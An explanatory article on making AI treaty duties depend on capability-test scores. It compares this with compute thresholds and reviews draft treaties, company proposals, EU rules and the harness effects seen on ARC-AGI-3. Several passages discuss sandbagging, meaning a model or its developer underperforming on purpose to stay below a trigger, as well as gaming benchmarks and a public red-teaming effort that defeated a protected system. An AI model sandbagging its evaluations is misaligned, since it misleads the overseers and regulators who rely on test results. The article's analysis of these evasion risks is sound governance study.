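# Capability test scores as triggers in an AI treaty

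## What a score trigger is and why a treaty would use one

A score trigger is a treaty clause that starts or stops a duty when an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches a set score on a named test. No AI treaty has such a clause yet, though some proposals and laws come close. Score triggers are attractive because no official has to judge whether a model is dangerous. Someone only has to run the test and compare the score with the number in the treaty.

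The tests used for a score trigger are capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do by a stated procedure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the two most common approaches. In benchmarking, testers give every model the same tasks and mark the answers by the same rule, so that models can be compared. A well-known example is MMLU, which tests general knowledge. In red-teaming, testers, often experts in some field, probe a single model in more depth and with less standardisation. A score trigger needs a benchmark because a red team produces findings and opinions, which can't be measured against a threshold such as 50%. On a benchmark, a model that solves 110 tasks out of 200 scores 55%, regardless of who counts the results.

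Someone also has to receive the test result. Proposals for an international AI agency tend to include a secretariat of permanent expert staff and a council of member states that votes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General as its secretariat and an Executive Council as its council. The technical body can decide quickly, but any one council member can veto its decisions.

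Such an agency remains a proposal. According to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, twenty countries and the European Union endorsed a statement in September 2026 that asked UN members to explore a new international institution for AI, but the United States and China did not sign it. Two months later UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to set up a framework with independent oversight within the next year, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

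### An example clause

The following clause is an invention. No draft treaty contains it, but it has every part that a real one would need.

> A Party shall halt further training of any model that solves at least 50% of the tasks in Test T, version 1, run under Protocol P.

A "Party" is a state that has joined the treaty. The rest comes apart like this:

| Part | Words in the clause | What the part settles |
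|---|---|---|
| Test | "the tasks in Test T" | Which abilities count |
| Version | "version 1" | Which edition of the tasks applies, if the test's makers later correct or replace some |
| Protocol | "run under Protocol P" | The conditions of the test, including the harness: the model's tools, memory, prompts and number of attempts |
| Statistic | "solves … of the tasks" | How hundreds of separate results become one figure, here the share of tasks solved |
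| Number | "at least 50%" | Where the duty begins |
| Duty | "shall halt further training" | What the Party must then do |

Negotiators would probably spend most of their time on the threshold score, because it is the part that a minister can understand, but the other parts matter as much. Suppose a model solves 48% of the tasks with one attempt at each and 56% with five. Whether the parties had settled on a threshold of 50% or 55%, perhaps after months of argument, the number of attempts allowed in Protocol P would determine whether training stops.

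### Ceiling triggers and release conditions

The example is a ceiling trigger, which imposes a duty when the score rises above a number, so the developer gains from a low score. A score trigger can also be a release condition, which lifts a restriction when the model reaches a number. The developer then gains from a high score. A second invented clause, for instance, might end the halt once the model refuses at least 99% of the dangerous requests in Test R.

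A release condition and a ceiling trigger look alike on paper, but they give the developer opposite incentives. Under a release condition, the developer wants the model to score well and may go too far by training it on the kind of question the test contains. Under a ceiling trigger, the developer has every reason to want a low score. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, anticipates both problems. It argues that if regulators rely on known benchmarks, developers might train models to score higher on measures of safety or lower on measures of dangerous ability without changing their real capabilities. Deliberate underperformance, whether by the model itself or at its developer's direction, is usually called sandbagging.

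Inspectors checking a release condition therefore have to find out whether the good result would hold up outside the test, while those checking a ceiling trigger have to find out whether the model could have done better. The second task is harder because they are looking for a capability the model has not shown. Heim and Koessler point out that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks a capability and that evaluations may produce many false negatives.

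A clause that lifts a restriction can also give the developer a reason to want a low score. Heim and Koessler would let a company relax its security measures if it establishes that its model stays below a specific level of capability, which creates the same incentive as a ceiling trigger. To see what a clause encourages, a drafter has to ask which result the developer wants.

### Why drafters want a number

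Some existing thresholds are written in words. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Someone has to decide whether the instructions are clear. This may work inside one company, where the people who apply the threshold can easily consult the people who wrote it. Governments that distrust each other are likely to dispute what "clear" means each time they apply the threshold.

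A numerical threshold makes the law more predictable, because a developer with access to Test T can run it during training and see how close the model is to 50%. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that developers can reliably determine a model's capabilities only after the fact, so they know the threshold in advance but not whether an expensive new model will cross it.

A score trigger also saves time. Under a clause about "unacceptable danger", the secretariat would have to assemble a case, the accused state would answer it, and the council would deliberate, all while training continued. Under the example clause, the duty begins as soon as a test produces the triggering score.

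Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind, so almost any lasting restraint requires international verification and mutual assurance. A shared score threshold also helps with this, because each government can see that its competitor's models face the same 50% threshold on the same tasks, without having to trust anyone's judgment of what is proportionate.

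The argument that probably weighs most with diplomats concerns the secretariat. In MIRI's draft, the council can recall the Director-General, and assessed contributions from the council's own members fund the regular budget. Suppose the Director-General of such a body announces that a model from one of those members is too dangerous to train further. The member can threaten the budget, call for a recall, or tell the press that the staff are working for a rival. If the announcement consists of a score, there is less to lean on and less to denounce: the staff did not choose the line. (They or someone else did choose the tasks, and the discretion may simply have moved there.)

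### Rules and standards

Lawyers know this choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, while an adjudicator decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody has done.

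Rules typically take more work to create than standards, because the lawmaker has to decide in advance what the law requires. Standards take more work to use, both for the people who must guess what the law requires of them and for the adjudicator who must apply it to past conduct. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out how it applies to them, which a rule often helps them do.

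In an AI treaty, the standard might read: "A Party shall halt further training of any model that poses an unacceptable danger to other Parties." Diplomats could draft that in an afternoon, but the example clause would take far longer because experts would have to write the tasks, specify the protocol and defend the choice of 50% over 40% or 70%. Nobody has a settled method for choosing that percentage. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports a survey of 166 experts, starts from the observation that it remains unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

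Lawmakers do most of the work on a rule when they write it, and the rule then saves a little work each time it settles a case easily. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs often. A speed limit applies to millions of drivers a day, but a treaty on the most advanced AI models might apply to only some dozens of models a year, and the parties would have to redo part of the drafting whenever Test T became outdated. The case for a score trigger looks rather weak if one considers only the work of drafting and applying it. It is stronger if one also considers the damage from a disputed decision between nuclear-armed states, which may have no adjudicator that both sides accept.

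Rules can also be overinclusive, catching harmless cases, and underinclusive, letting harmful ones through, and a benchmark can be both. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports an argument by Righetti that a model which fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer questions about biology and still be of little use to a novice who wants to build a weapon. If that is right, a ceiling trigger would err mostly by stopping harmless models, unless sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on the test) lets dangerous ones through.

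Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the question of how detailed the law is, and drafters should too. A standard can consist of a single adjective. A complicated clause that combined ten tests with different weights would still be a rule, because its content would be set before anyone trained a model. Drafters who find one test and one number too crude can therefore add tests without giving discretion back to the staff.

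### The usual alternative: counting computation

Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for AI treaties generally start from a compute threshold rather than a test score. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The proposed limits differ by a factor of ten thousand. In principle, the count is a chip's speed multiplied by the time it runs and the number of chips. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A thousand such chips at full speed for ten weeks would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴.

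A developer can do this calculation before training starts, using the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Outsiders can check it too, because companies that rent out computing power can monitor how much a customer uses without seeing the model's design. The measure is also hard to cheat, according to Heim and Koessler, because with the same methods, less computation produces a less capable model, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on a specific benchmark with little loss of real ability.

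MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that thresholds would ideally be placed directly on capabilities. It uses compute instead because a model's capabilities can be known only after training, and "by then it might be too late." The delay matters, Barnett explains, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models are around one terabyte in size, so anyone can copy them, and a state may have no way of proving to another that it has deleted every copy.

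This is a serious objection to the example clause. Inspectors could run Test T on the intermediate versions that a developer saves during training, so the clause could stop a run halfway, but the version that scored 50% would already exist. A drafter who accepts this objection would have to set the threshold well below the level that anyone considers dangerous, and hope that the score does not jump from below the threshold to a dangerous level between one saved version and the next.

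Compute thresholds have their own weakness because they measure an input. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk. But Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute as a less direct measure of risk than capability, which is itself an imperfect guide.

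The computation needed for a given capability also falls over time as researchers find more efficient methods. Barnett collects estimates that range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. In two years, a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 10²⁴ at the slow rate and less than 3 × 10²¹ at the fast one. By then, a developer could reach that capability without making a declaration under a 10²⁵ FLOP limit.

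For a developer who stays under a limit, the drift may be slower than those figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the scale of training. One was the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, small training runs would have gained less. The finding rests partly on extrapolation, and the exact multipliers are sensitive to an estimate of how the older designs scaled, so a treaty drafter could not safely rely on it.

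Developers can also add capability in ways that barely raise the count of training operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for some purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, and that developers can distil a large model's abilities into a cheaper one. They can also let a model compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach their duties only to training. A score trigger has the advantage here because, if testers run the finished system properly, the score rises whichever method the developer used.

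Regulators can lower a compute threshold as methods improve, but doing so requires judgment. Heim and Koessler want a review at least every couple of months, and they admit that it is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Better methods are a reason to lower it. Evidence that the models above it are harmless is a reason to raise it, and so is the growing number of small firms that can reach it as hardware gets cheaper. The researcher Sara Hooker has called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and that capability evaluations should then determine what the developer has to do.

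A treaty with the example clause would need a filter like this anyway. The words "any model" cover every model trained within a Party's borders, including a student's project on a single graphics card, and no secretariat could run Test T on all of them.

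## Proposals and laws that make duties depend on test results

Most draft AI treaties use training computation as that filter, and many use nothing else. Others add testing but leave a committee to decide what the results mean. In late 2026 a few proposals came closer to the example clause. They name a measurement and call for a limit on it, but do not yet specify the limit.

### Numbers without a test

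Under MIRI's draft treaty, states would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. Scholefield and colleagues collected the limits in several other drafts, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. Some of these drafts have a second limit, above which only an international laboratory may train models, and Bilge's has a third, above which nobody may.

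| Proposal | Regulation begins (FLOP) | Only an international laboratory may train | Nobody may train |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²² | – | 10²⁴ |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | – |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | – | – |

These numbers would need regular review. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, the member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its numbers.

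PauseAI adds a second criterion, "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4". This slightly resembles a score trigger, because anyone with access to both models can give them the same tasks, but PauseAI does not specify the tasks. A new model might beat GPT-4 at mathematics long before it does at other tasks. The word "expected" also makes the criterion depend on a forecast rather than a result. PauseAI notes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the criterion may be hard to enforce.

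MIRI's draft uses a number to determine when its ban begins, but describes the conditions for ending it in words. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes several of these conditions, including "strong misuse and proliferation controls" and an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods". ASI is artificial superintelligence, and alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Someone would have to write a test for either condition before its result could be used to lift the ban.

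### Drafts in which a body judges the results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which a compute threshold determines which models need oversight. Above it, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development "if risks are unacceptable". The decision to pause would therefore depend on a standard, unacceptable risk, rather than on the compute threshold.

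Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a scheme closer in form to a score trigger. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they have adequate precautions in place. Failing an evaluation is a more definite condition than "unacceptable", and the scheme would become a score trigger once someone specified the evaluations and the pass mark.

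Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention with two levels of risk, neither of which is defined numerically. Only an international laboratory could develop a model above the "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop one above the "unacceptable" level "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available".

Leaving so much open is reasonable because it lets a committee consider the limits of testing when it reads a result, which a fixed score would not allow. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues add that small changes to the prompts can greatly change a model's benchmark results and that nobody can anticipate every way an AI system might cause harm.

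Righetti suggests working backwards from a result that would convince policymakers and the public. Righetti's hypothetical example is a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. A treaty could set a threshold for the trial's result, such as the difference in success rates between people with and without the model's help. The trial would probably take far longer than a benchmark run, and training would presumably continue in the meantime.

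Miotti and Wasil would avoid that delay by shifting the burden of proof to developers, who would have to produce "affirmative evidence of safety" before continuing. The tests would then serve as release conditions.

A duty can also depend on a number that assessors estimate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation, includes the rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average. Like a score trigger, the rule ties a duty to a figure produced by a set procedure, but this figure summarises opinions about the future. A government that disliked the result could therefore attack the assessors, which a score trigger is supposed to prevent. The AI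 Futures Project considers this the best of its options if someone could run it well, but acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a malicious government could use the rule to punish companies it dislikes.

### Capabilities described in words

Other proposals start from what an AI system must never be able to do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published a list of such "red lines" in Beijing in 2024. One covers systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill against AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to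 Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

It is hard to say when a model has crossed one of these lines, even though the lines themselves are easy to support. For example, a model might break into a simulated company network once in twenty attempts, with no defenders present. Governments that had signed the same wording could disagree about whether that result crosses the line on cyberattacks, or whether it would take ten successes in twenty or one success against a defended network. Each could still believe that it was complying.

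One fix would be to attach a benchmark of long, realistic tasks that take a skilled person days or weeks. Testers could then measure a model's autonomy by how many of the tasks it completes without help. The parties would still have to agree on what share of the tasks a model must complete to meet the threshold, and writing and marking tasks of that length would take people a great deal of time.

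AI companies' safety frameworks have a similar structure to several of the treaty proposals. A company promises that if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, the company will have certain protections in place before going further. Holden Karnofsky calls these promises "if-then commitments" and the capabilities that trigger them "tripwires". In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) admits that the existing commitments are often relatively vague and lack extensive justification. He defends them as first versions, like an early release of software, which companies can try out and improve as they notice problems. He suggests that critics should worry less about rigour than about how often companies revise their frameworks.

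This is good advice for a company, which can replace its framework whenever its managers agree, but it doesn't apply well to a treaty. Dozens of governments may need years to agree on an amendment, and a state that benefits from a vague first version has little reason to improve it.

### A speed limit counted in days

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. They include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. Such a limit might be a ceiling trigger on a test of AI research ability, or a cap on the share of research that AI systems do.

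The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic will start with 14 days. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News adds in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that the legal waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities and that the responsible agency could extend it.

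A rule that requires a fixed waiting period still needs a way to decide which models have to wait. Anthropic's own promise of a 14-day wait covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), which dismisses 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. A company that wanted to skip the wait could say that its new model is only a modest improvement. A score on a named test would settle that, so even this rule may need a score trigger.

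During the 14-day waiting period, Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as that research and what counts as capabilities research, with nobody checking its decisions.

Even a perfectly enforced wait may achieve less than its length suggests, because researchers keep using the best AI model they already have. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. Both figures depend on that model's assumptions, but they suggest that a rule can be easy to measure and still have rather little effect on the outcome its author cares about.

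Amodei's fifth principle is closer to the example clause. According to Mynavi News, it would let authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain capability level but fails the safety and security standards for that level. Mynavi News gives no test or number for the level. A law based on this principle would need both a ceiling trigger on capability and a release condition on safety.

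### Perplexity: a measurement without a limit

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a proposal that has almost every part of a score trigger. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

The measure comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). To test the result, the developer takes a text that was not in the training data and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

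log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% every time has a log-perplexity of 0.69. At 37%, it would be 0.99. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a duty tied to a perplexity limit would begin when a model's score falls below the limit, not when it rises above it as with a ceiling trigger.

OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI doesn't know what these capabilities will be and may not be testing for them.

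Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes Pachocki as wanting an industry standard with "a first limit on development", followed by more limits.

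Pachocki's proposal, written in the form of the example clause, might read: "A developer shall not train a model with a log-perplexity below 0.70 on Dataset D until it has a monitoring method that meets Standard M." The 0.70 is a guess, taken from the top of the range where OpenAI expects trouble, because reports of the proposal give that range and the scores of past models but not the limit. The proposal would bind companies, by their own promise, rather than states.

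Perplexity is simpler to test than performance on a benchmark of tasks, because the tester feeds in the text and reads off the probabilities without having to choose tools or settle how many attempts to allow. It also reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone.

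Comparing companies is harder because, as Pachocki acknowledges, they use different test texts and train on different data. Hindustan Times points out that they also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with the logarithms adding up to −990 for each. If the passage is 1,000 tokens for the first model and 1,200 for the second, their log-perplexities are 0.99 and about 0.83, and the second model looks far more advanced. Drafters could solve the token problem by dividing by the number of characters instead. But a company that trains mostly on code would still do better on a test made of code than a company that trains mostly on novels.

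The measure's bigger gap is that it misses everything that happens after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but thinks a complete regime would have to make up for its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

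Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% (95% CI*, tried to measure how much this matters using downloadable reasoning models and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as a single capability scale made from many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the most advanced companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that they do, and a cap might slow progress less than this because companies would have a strong incentive to move their effort into the later stages of training.

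An index of many benchmarks would catch those later stages. The AI Futures Project mentions a rule under which companies could use AI systems for AI research only if the systems are "below a certain ECI capability threshold", where ECI is the Epoch index. It does not specify the threshold. The rule appears only in a parenthesis, as the more complicated alternative to letting companies use models that they trained at least nine months earlier. As with Amodei's speed limit, the AI Futures Project chose a time-based rule although a capability measure was available.

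They also describe a way to use the index in which no score triggers anything. Companies would have to devote, for example, 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. The government would measure capabilities regularly and adjust those shares. An official would use the score as evidence but still have to decide, so a wrong score would do less harm than under the example clause. However, this would keep the discretion that a score trigger is meant to remove.

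### Benchmarks in European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act already makes some legal duties depend partly on test results. Article 51 triggers extra duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. Regulators assess these capabilities with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them.

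The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below that number. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the model's size, its training data, its training computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model", and its reach. One of these criteria has a number attached. The Annex presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. It doesn't name a benchmark or set a score. (The Commission may amend the criteria.)

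A developer can therefore work out beforehand whether a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and can count its business customers, but it cannot tell from a benchmark result whether the Commission will designate the model. A bad result is a ground for the Commission to act, but one it weighs against the rest of the list.

The United States is further from using test scores as triggers. An executive order of June 2026 started a voluntary, classified evaluation of AI models' cyber capabilities. Secrecy usefully keeps the tasks out of training data. But a company can decline a voluntary test, and a foreign government can't check a classified one, so neither feature would work in a treaty between rivals without some way to show the other side what happened in the tests.

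### Finke's case for deciding later

Finke thinks states could, in principle, restrict AI systems by what they can do, for instance by prohibiting systems that can replicate themselves autonomously. Such a treaty would need no plan for relaxing its limits later, because it would prohibit only systems with dangerous capabilities. A compute threshold is a proxy for danger, so someone eventually has to raise it.

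He nevertheless prefers compute limits for now, partly because of "the lack of an adversarially robust specification of levels of capability", meaning a definition that still works when companies and governments try to get around it. He also expects disagreement about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. The first objection applies particularly to the example clause, "Solves at least 50% of the tasks in Test T". The clause is precise, but a developer could still arrange for its model to solve only 49%.

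A treaty that limits compute must also settle when to relax the limit. Finke found little guidance in the arms-control and environmental agreements he surveyed, which mostly regulate how a single state may leave. None sets out specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. He therefore compares several possible conditions by their accuracy, verifiability, precedent and how much sovereignty they leave to the parties. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of whether AI has become safe. He considers progress in safety research and in society's preparedness the most accurate condition, though it is harder to verify.

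One version of that condition would lift the restriction once someone builds a system that exceeds a set capability level and produces no harmful output when testers attack it. Finke illustrates the difficulty with an experiment by Zou and colleagues. Testers with good incentives spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected system. They often obtained harmful output, but no single tester managed it on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the system to public attack, several people found strategies within five days that worked on all ten. A treaty that had accepted the first result as a pass would have lifted the restriction on a system that was still vulnerable.

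Finke recommends none of these conditions by itself. In his scheme, the compute limit applies from the first day of a five-year agreement, and a new organisation uses the five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions must address catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society and AI systems that escape control. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties agreed to research the problem before they agreed on measures. Finke puts the restrictions first because AI develops much faster than the ozone hole did. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far.

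The new organisation could propose a score trigger if it had a test it trusted by then, but the parties would still have to accept the proposal. If they can't agree after five years, they may end the agreement or extend it by two years, though an extension also requires agreement. A government that wanted the limits gone could reject every condition, however sensible, and wait. Finke suggests a variation that requires the consent of only some signatories, though the states with the most advanced AI would presumably insist on being among them.

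## How a test run becomes a score, and how uncertain the score is

Finke's new organisation could propose a score trigger only if governments trusted the test behind it. Whether they should trust it depends on how testers turn a model's behaviour into a percentage, which takes more decisions than the example clause suggests.

Suppose Test T has 200 tasks, and in one of them the model must break into a small simulated company network and read a file. The tester loads the task into the harness, the software around the model, and the harness gives the model the instructions. The model replies with a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. A grader then marks the attempt pass or fail. If the protocol allows five attempts at each task, the tester has to turn 1,000 marks into one percentage to compare with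 the treaty's 50%.

The score also depends on how the protocol counts repeated attempts, which the word "solves" in the example clause doesn't specify. If the model reads the file in two of its five attempts, the task adds 0.4 to the total when the protocol averages the attempts, 1 when a single success is enough, and 0 when the model must succeed in most attempts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which government institutes from several countries gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking exercises. One model solved 45 of the exercises in some attempts but not in others, so it would score 57 percentage points higher if one success were enough than if all ten attempts had to succeed.

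### Whether a high score means danger

Testers choose the tasks before they run a test. A test is valid if it measures what its users want to know. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes two ways a test can be invalid. It may measure the wrong ability, or it may measure the right one under conditions so artificial that the result doesn't carry over to real use. NAAIMES also warns that automatic grading encourages testers to choose abilities that a machine can easily mark. Treaty drafters who want to keep officials' judgment out of the result would be especially tempted to choose such abilities.

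In a 2024 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti uses a series of ever harder biology tests to argue that passing a dangerous-capability test proves little. AI models scored as well as the top 1% of Biology Olympiad competitors, but sceptics could reply that the models were repeating facts anyone can look up. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then had experts write questions that an internet search wouldn't answer, and the models did as well as PhD students who spent an hour on each. That was still a written test. When the start-up FutureHouse asked models to work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong, they did far worse than PhD researchers. Righetti points out that even if a later model passes, a layperson might not know what to ask it, or might ruin the experiment by touching a bottle with the pipette.

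Making a weapon takes knowledge, planning, equipment and hands-on skill, and a novice who lacks any one of these will probably fail. A test usually covers only one of them. A low score therefore suggests that the model can't supply something necessary, but a high score is no evidence about the other requirements.

A low score is reassuring only if the skill is necessary and the score reflects what the model can do at its best. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety arguments often rest on the premise that a model which hasn't shown a capability in testing probably can't cause harm with it. FutureHouse's result shows how that premise can fail. As Righetti notes, the humans in the comparison could use tools and the models couldn't, so the models may have been more capable than they looked.

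Righetti's proposed solution is the randomised trial mentioned earlier, in which novices would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a secure laboratory set up like one in a garage, and perhaps three months. A treaty clause tied to the result would be much closer to the harm that worries the drafters. They would still have to choose a threshold, and Righetti doesn't know whether 5% of participants would have to succeed to justify drastic action, or 50%.

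Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in February 2026. They had 153 novices work in a biology laboratory, some with AI models and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without, or about four people compared with five. This is reassuring about the mid-2025 models used in the trial. But with so few successes, the data are consistent with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about ten percentage points to raising it by about seven. If a treaty had set its trigger at an increase of five points, the trial result would have been below the trigger, but the true effect could still have been above it. Trials with people can be more valid than benchmarks but less precise, because people are slow and expensive to test and few of them succeed.

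### The software around the model

The harness can change the score even when the tasks stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the aim for itself. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people took, so a model can win a game and still lose points for taking too many actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

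ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, got 62.7% with its Standard harness. That harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. ARC Prize got 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Under a hypothetical treaty clause that halts training at 80%, OpenAI would have to stop only if the Adapter result counted.

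Running the test again wouldn't resolve the disagreement. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 34 points higher on the Adapter than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

The gap seems to come mostly from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public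 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the effect is hard to dismiss because ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an even larger gap in percentage points.

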